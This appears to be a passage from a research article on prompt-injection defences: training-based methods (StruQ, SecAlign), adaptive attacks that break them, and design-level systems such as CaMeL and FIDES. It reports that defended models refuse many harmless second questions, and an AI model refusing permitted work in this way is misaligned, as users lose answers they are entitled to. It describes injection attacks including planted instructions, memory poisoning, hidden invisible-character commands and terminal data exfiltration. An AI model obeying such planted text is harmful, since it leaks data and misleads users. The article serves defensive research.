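|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 95.7% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
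| SEP (general instructions) | 99.7% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| TaskTracker (general instructions) | 19.6% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| InjecAgent (tool use) | 53.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo (tool use) | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| WASP (web browsing, attack completed) | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The training data contained none of these attacks and no agent tasks. Meta SecAlign also seems to have learned to treat commands in the data it is given as text to work on. When the researchers asked it to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

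The protection depends on the application putting outside text in a separate "input" role. If a user pastes an article into a message, as in OpenAI's example of the productivity article, a planted postscript becomes part of the user's message. The training doesn't teach the model to ignore it there.

The training pairs are also biased. The method draws the planted instruction from a random example, so the undesired answer nearly always concerns a different subject. A list of colours is easy to tell from a workshop announcement, and a pair like that would not teach the model to prefer an announcement for 10 a.m. to one for 11 a.m. This may help explain why Meta SecAlign did so much worse against NTBench's near targets than against its baseline attacks.

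### Attackers who know the defence

In *May I have your Attention?* (2025), Pandya, Labunets and colleagues attacked StruQ and SecAlign with full access to the models' weights. They used 40 test examples from the original evaluations and the same harmless goal of making the model print a fixed word.

| Defended model | Planted text about as long as in the original tests | Slightly longer planted text |
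|---|---|---|
| StruQ, Llama 3 8B | 77.5% | – |
| StruQ, Mistral 7B | 95% | – |
| SecAlign, Llama 3 8B | 20% | 57.5 to 72.5% |
| SecAlign, Mistral 7B | 75% | 77.5 to 82.5% |

The StruQ figures combine an existing attack with a new one that the researchers tried on the remaining examples. With only 40 examples, each success adds 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little. The jump on Llama 3 matters more because it took only five extra tokens, and an attacker writing an email or web page has room for thousands.

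Pandya and colleagues admit that their attacker is often unrealistic, because he knows the whole context window as well as the model's weights. In a similar test by Meta SecAlign's developers, attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model succeeded 47.1% of the time. That was about half the rate for the undefended model (98.1%), but far above the single-digit rates for fixed attacks.

In a larger study, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions tested 12 published defences against injections and jailbreaks. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the rate above 90% for most of the 12.

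Adaptive attacks succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Defences that rely on delimiters or classifiers did little better, and the most resistant classifier still let through 71% of attacks. More than 500 people also competed to break some of the defences. In a selected set of scenarios, the automated attack succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in each scenario.

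The 96% is the share of cases in which a persistent search eventually found a working attack, so it doesn't mean the original 2% was wrong. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the minimum needed. They also warn against using their results to rank the defences, because they tested the defences in different ways.

They draw a lesson about training from earlier work with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks didn't protect those classifiers from new ones, and only training against attacks that kept adapting to the model gave meaningful protection. SecAlign did not include this step because of its cost. Chen and colleagues now list it as future work and write that prompt injection is not solved.

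### What the training teaches by accident

Some defended models reject harmless text because it superficially resembles an attack. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether StruQ and SecAlign rely on three superficial cues: the position of a request, particular words and an unfamiliar subject.

To test the effect of position, the researchers put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. Both were harmless, and a good assistant would answer both. The table shows results for MMLU, a test with questions from 57 subjects.

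| Model | Defence | First question refused | Second question refused | Second question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

The defended models handled the first question much as before but rejected many of the second questions. When the researchers asked the Mistral version of StruQ five questions in a row, refusals rose steadily from the first to the last. Meta SecAlign's developers independently found the same fault when their early version ignored the final instruction. Li and colleagues didn't test the finished Meta SecAlign, whose varied training positions were meant to remove this fault.

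This bias could make a model less safe as well as less convenient to use. If the user in the workshop example adds the condition about contact details at the end of the request, the model might ignore the condition and publish the phone number even without an attack.

The evidence on particular words is weaker. The researchers tested 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. SecAlign's Llama model refused 15.9% of them, compared with 7.1% for the undefended model, but its Mistral model refused none. Li and colleagues highlight a rise in false refusals of up to 50 percentage points, but that figure comes from a separate guard classifier and compares two different sets of prompts. Deleting the suspicious words reduced that classifier's refusals only from 58.5% to 47.7%. The words clearly mattered for another classifier, whose refusals fell from 53.9% to 23.8%.

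For unfamiliar subjects, the researchers measured average accuracy on three sets of exam questions. Llama 3's score fell from 31.6% to 12.8% with StruQ and to 22.4% with SecAlign. The researchers didn't compare familiar subjects with unfamiliar ones, so the loss could be a general side effect of the training.

All three tests used small models. They are mainly useful for showing that a low attack success rate doesn't by itself mean a model can recognise an attack. For example, a model that ignored the last sentence of every input would also do well against injections that always come last.

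### Why one model can have many success rates

A developer may publish an attack success rate in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, but the rate on one test is a poor guide to the rate on another. Chen and colleagues report that planted instructions succeeded against GPT-5 0.2% of the time on AgentDojo and 52.6% on SEP. The rate was 70% in PIArena and 22.8% with the LLMail-Inject emails. The choice of attacks can also change which model ranks higher. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than Claude Opus 5 against NTBench's baseline attacks but worse against its near targets.

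The definition of success can matter just as much. On WASP, the undefended Llama model began to follow the attacker's instructions in 20.2% of cases but completed the attack in only 2.4%. Two companies using different definitions could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of about eight for the same behaviour. Both figures are useful, since an agent that starts an attack but lacks the ability to finish it may succeed after an upgrade.

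The result also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether the attacker can learn from failures. Some published rates are for the model alone, while others are for the model with filters running around it. Chen and colleagues note that their results for commercial systems include whatever private defences the companies use, so they don't treat those results as directly comparable with Meta SecAlign's. A fair comparison would give the same attackers the same number of attempts on each complete product, with its normal safeguards on, and count success the same way.

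### Whether a lower rate raises the attacker's costs

Defenders can accept all this and still argue that the training is worthwhile. According to Damianakis and Psounis, researchers now broadly agree that prompt injection can be contained but not solved, and developers mostly present these defences as ways to reduce the risk. Nasr and colleagues also grant that imperfect detectors can stop unsophisticated attackers. On this view, a defence succeeds if an attack requires too many resources or carries too much risk to be worth trying.

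The AgentDojo figures give a rough test. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that some failures also expose the attacker. If a failed attempt leads the operator to block him with probability q, his chance of succeeding before that happens is

p / (p + (1 − p)q)

The last column of the table assumes that q is 10%. The two columns before it assume that nobody ever blocks him.

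| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Chance of success before being blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7% (undefended Llama 3.3) | 5 | 19 | 63% |
| 1.9% (Meta SecAlign) | 37 | 157 | 16% |
| 0.2% (GPT-5) | 347 | 1,497 | 2% |

If failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker, the training only delays him. Sending an extra 32 emails takes little effort, and he can send them to different people. At a 0.2% success rate, 10,000 emails would still produce 20 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But if the operator notices even a tenth of the failures, Meta SecAlign's lower rate cuts the attacker's chance of success from 63% to 16%. The defenders' argument therefore applies best to products that record suspicious instructions and act on them, and to attackers who need one particular victim.

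The independence assumption favours the defence, because these success rates come from fixed attacks. Meta SecAlign's weights are free to download, so an attacker can practise on his own copy without anyone seeing his failures. This takes computing power. Pandya and colleagues ran each model about 256,000 times per example in their main tests. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure even if breaking it takes a day on a cluster of graphics processors, because an attacker can pay for that.

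The attacker may also be able to spread that cost over many victims if the same text works on other systems, as some of the LLMail-Inject emails did. The cost may still outweigh any gain from attacking an assistant that can only summarise public web pages, but probably not from attacking one that can move money or read a company's mail.

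## CaMeL: limiting what a planted instruction can do

Training and filters make a model less likely to obey a planted instruction, but attackers who adapt their methods have got past both. Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes obey and limit what can happen when it does. The best-known example is CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in the 2025 paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*.

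CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, one language model plans and can use tools but never reads third-party content, while another reads that content but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that this split protects the choice of actions but not the data that goes into them. CaMeL adds labels and policies to protect the data.

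### One request, step by step

Suppose the user in the workshop example asks the assistant to write the announcement from the notes, leave out private contact details and email the result to the members' list. The planning model sees this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program, roughly like this:

```
notes = read_file("workshop notes")
text  = ask_reader("Write a public announcement without private contact details", notes)
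send_email("members list", text)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program one line at a time.

1. It fetches the notes and attaches a label that records where they came from and who may read them. Here the source is a file that outsiders can add to, and only the two organisers may read it.
2. It gives the notes to the second model, the quarantined one. If the notes contain a planted sentence, this model may obey it, but all it can do is return some text. The interpreter stores that text without showing it to the planning model, and the text inherits the label of the notes.
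3. Before sending the email, it runs a policy, a small function that looks at the tool, the recipient, the text and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny".

A planted sentence that tells the assistant to email a copy to a stranger now has no effect, because the program contains no such step and the model that read the sentence can't add one. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses designs of this kind with computer-checked proofs, concludes that an injection can't add a tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) adds that a program may contain branches, such as sending a reminder only if the notes mention a deadline. Untrusted text can influence which branch the interpreter takes, but it can't create a new one.

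### What the labels add

A fixed program can still send the wrong thing to the wrong person. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send the announcement to the address in the notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and a planted sentence can make it return a different one. The program then runs exactly as the planning model wrote it, and a stranger gets the email. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* describes a similar leak in a design without labels, where the quarantined model copies private notes into a reply and the program sends it.

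CaMeL can catch the false address because the label stays with it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of such agents, describes an email task in which the recipient's address comes from an untrusted message. The planted text couldn't change the subject or body, which came from the program. The address kept its untrusted label, so a policy can block any email to it. According to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), policies can also stop confidential documents from going to unauthorised recipients, even if the quarantined model took the address from a source that contained an injection.

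However, an address that an organiser typed into the notes has the same label as one that an attacker planted there, so the policy has to block both or require the user to confirm the address.

### Security and completed tasks

According to the summary in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo's simulated tasks, and agents using it completed about as many tasks as without it. Other researchers later found very low attack success rates too, but in two of their tests, agents using CaMeL completed few tasks.

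| Test | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo extended to teams of agents (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | 12.9% | 0.2% | – |
| 40 AgentDojo cases rewritten as on-topic injections (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues) | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| 90 task-tampering cases (Zhang and colleagues) | 17.0% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The last figure is for runs with no attack, in which undefended agents completed 95.3% of the tasks. In the 40 rewritten cases, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues also tested a defence that uses a language model to remove planted instructions. It let through three attacks, compared with CaMeL's one, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks.

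Such low completion rates make CaMeL's security harder to judge. An agent that stops before it issues a refund can't refund the wrong amount, so some attacks probably failed only because the agent didn't finish the task. The tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests were also a poor fit for CaMeL, because agents had to find amounts and recipients while they worked, and CaMeL accepted these values only from trusted fields.

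### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which fields to trust and what each tool may do with untrusted data. Zhang and colleagues wrote the policies for their own tests and assigned a trust label to each field of every tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies, because choosing among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary and would have affected their results. Their 0.2% is therefore the result of separating planning from reading, without any policies.

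The workshop example shows why the choice is hard. Only the organisers may read the notes, but the announcement is for everyone on the list. A policy that lets private text go only to people who may read its sources would block the email the user asked for. The developer could make an exception for recipients the user has named, but it would cover the whole text, because everything the quarantined model writes from the notes has the same label. If a planted sentence got that model to include the organiser's phone number, the number would go out too. Keeping the number in a separate field, which the program never passes to the quarantined model, would prevent this, but someone would have to organise the notes that way.

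CaMeL also applies its policies to one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. No single call can break that rule, so CaMeL has no natural way to express it. Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the whole program against such rules before it runs. If a required approval is missing, CaMeLoT sends the planning model an example of how the program could go wrong so that the model can repair it. This can keep a long run from failing at the last step, though the check sometimes rejects safe programs with loops.

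### Information-flow control for agents

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a much older security technique that tracks where data comes from and restricts where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies the technique in a Microsoft system called FIDES. CaMeL fixes the whole plan in advance, but in FIDES the planning model chooses each step after the previous one has run, as in an ordinary agent. FIDES hides any result that is less trusted than what the model has already read, and shows the model only a variable name, which it can pass to another tool.

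Each value has a label with two parts. One records whether the value is trusted, and the other is the set S of people who may read it. A text that draws on values x and y counts as trusted only if both are trusted, and its permitted readers are

S = Sₓ ∩ Sᵧ

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both. FIDES then applies two basic rules. An action with serious consequences must come from a trusted context, and information may go to a set of recipients R only if

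R ⊆ S

Some tasks require the planning model to use information from untrusted text. If a user wants a calendar entry only when an email proposes a meeting, FIDES can use a quarantined model to check the email and pass only a yes or no to the planning model. A yes or no can't contain an instruction, though an attacker could still cause a wrong answer.

On AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o agent. Hiding untrusted results reduced this to 21, and adding policies reduced it to zero. The table shows the share of tasks agents completed when not under attack.

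| Tasks | Undefended agent | The same agent with policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted results restored much of the task completion lost to the policies, except in travel, but FIDES still completed only about half to four-fifths as many tasks as the undefended agent. Some of these failures are intentional, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies forbid. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel figure to 68%.

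The finding of zero successful injections depends partly on how Costa and colleagues ran the test. They marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, but a developer can't know in advance which fields real attacks will use. AgentDojo's scoring also counted three successful attacks against FIDES, which they ruled out after inspecting the runs. One reason they gave in the study for ruling out a success was that the attack had changed only some text and not what the agent did. By that standard, an attack that put the wrong time in an announcement wouldn't count.

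### Six design patterns

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action that could do harm. The paper describes six ways to achieve this, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up |
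|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Any task that depends on a result |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads untrusted text | New steps in response to what it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Detailed answers, and comparisons between documents |
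| Dual LLM | One model plans and another reads without tools | Plans that depend on the content of the text |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and quarantined models | Tasks that it can't plan in advance |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's message once the model has acted on it | Replies that refer to details of the message |

Map-reduce can tightly limit what an attacker can do. If an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model can read each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker who plants instructions in a file can then only get that file included with the invoices, which they could also do by writing a real invoice.

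The patterns that fix a plan are more open to attack. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. A planted calendar entry can change the email's contents in any way the attacker likes, though it can't change the recipient. The researchers believe general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents that can do only particular jobs.

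### An announcement for 11 a.m.

The workshop announcement has the same weakness. If an attacker plants an instruction in the notes to change the starting time to 11 a.m., the quarantined model follows it, and the program emails the result to the list that the user named. The policy allows this email, and no rule about labels could block it without also blocking a correct announcement, which would come from the same notes and have the same label.

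Costa and colleagues acknowledge this problem in FIDES, where an email could contain an instruction to return an empty summary. They suggest a stricter policy that also requires the contents of a message to be trusted. This policy would stop the false announcement, but also every other announcement based on the notes.

Taking the starting time from the organiser's calendar would protect the time but not the rest of the text. A planted sentence could still make the text say that the lunch is cancelled or that there is an entrance fee. Many of NTBench's near targets are changes of this kind.

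Changing an answer can also leak data. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues describe an attack on a command-line assistant whose user asked about one customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction planted in a cell made the model put data from other rows into its answer as a control sequence. When the macOS Terminal program displayed the answer, it sent the data out in a network request. The model hadn't called any tool, so a policy that checks only tool calls would have missed the leak. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore want developers to make sure an agent's output is safe too, for instance that it can't leak data through links.

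### Attacks that the labels miss

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues classify injections along nine dimensions to show which defences apply to which attacks. Some of these dimensions matter much less for CaMeL and FIDES than for a detector, because neither system has to recognise an injection. An attacker therefore gains little by hiding the text, encoding it or splitting it across several documents. The source of the text and the change it is meant to cause matter far more.

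| What the injection does | Effect of a fixed plan, labels and policies |
|---|---|
| Adds an action that the task doesn't need | The plan has no place for it |
| Changes a recipient or an amount | A policy can refuse, if someone wrote one for that value |
| Changes the wording of an answer or email | The change usually gets through |
| Arrives through a trusted source | The label wrongly marks it as safe |
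| Stores a rule in the assistant's memory | The rule may return later as trusted text |

A trusted source can still contain an injection if an employee turns against the company or an outsider tampers with the source. In one case that Chang, Nikolić and colleagues examined, Rehberger added a command in invisible characters to a legitimate set of instructions for coding agents. A user who installed the instructions would have trusted them, and Claude would have read the hidden command along with the rest. A system that relies on labels would have labeled the command as trusted, just like the genuine instructions.

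Memory can turn untrusted text into trusted text, as happened with the Einstein document in Copilot. Passing work between agents can do the same, even if each agent uses CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents handling a request to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. A database record contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw the record, but its program put the summary into a written request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model added an email to the outside address.

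They fixed this by sending the request and the data through separate channels, so that the data kept its label. In their benchmark, this lowered the attack success rate from 0.2% to zero. The agents completed fewer tasks, but the drop was modest for the strongest models. The original 0.2% rate was a poor indicator of the gap because the benchmark's attacks had rarely exploited it.

### Contained or eliminated

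Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) have both said publicly since late 2025 that prompt injection can be contained but not solved. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that "the best we can hope for is reducing the likelihood or impact of attacks."

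He calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with the model's tools. He recommends giving a model that reads someone's text no more privileges than that person has. He also suggests logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts, and being wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. He thinks a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use of a language model.

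The best argument against this view is that we should judge the whole system, not just the model. The fix for SQL injection guarantees that text typed into a web form never runs as a command. It doesn't stop people from entering false names, and nobody expects it to. CaMeL offers a similar guarantee for tool calls, since the plan comes from the user and third-party content enters only as data.

This guarantee also differs in kind from a low attack success rate. For one labelled plan, *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that private notes stay secret however the quarantined model behaves. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeatedly rewording the injection, whereas repeated attempts defeated SecAlign and most of the filters. On this argument, developers can already eliminate injected actions, and the false starting time is just bad data, which is a problem for every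 system that uses outside information.

The comparison with SQL does not hold for that starting time. A database stores a false name because somebody entered it as a name. The quarantined model writes 11 a.m., although the notes still say 10 a.m., because it followed a sentence it should have treated as data. The model that reads the notes can therefore still confuse instructions with data. Damianakis and Psounis make the same point about even the strongest guarantees of this kind.

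The proofs also cover only what the formal model includes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that private notes can leak if an attacker sees the details of requests that the system refused. Costa and colleagues note that the order of an agent's tool calls can also reveal information, and that preventing this completely would make the agent too restricted to be practical.

The two sides disagree more about how to describe these designs than about what to build. David C himself refers developers to CaMeL and the six design patterns. Where a developer can list an assistant's permitted actions in advance, "contained" understates what these designs achieve, because they can rule out whole kinds of attack. The word fits an assistant that writes text people rely on, or that has to decide what to do from what it reads. An email assistant usually does both, so its developer can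 rule out messages to strangers but can't rule out a false summary.
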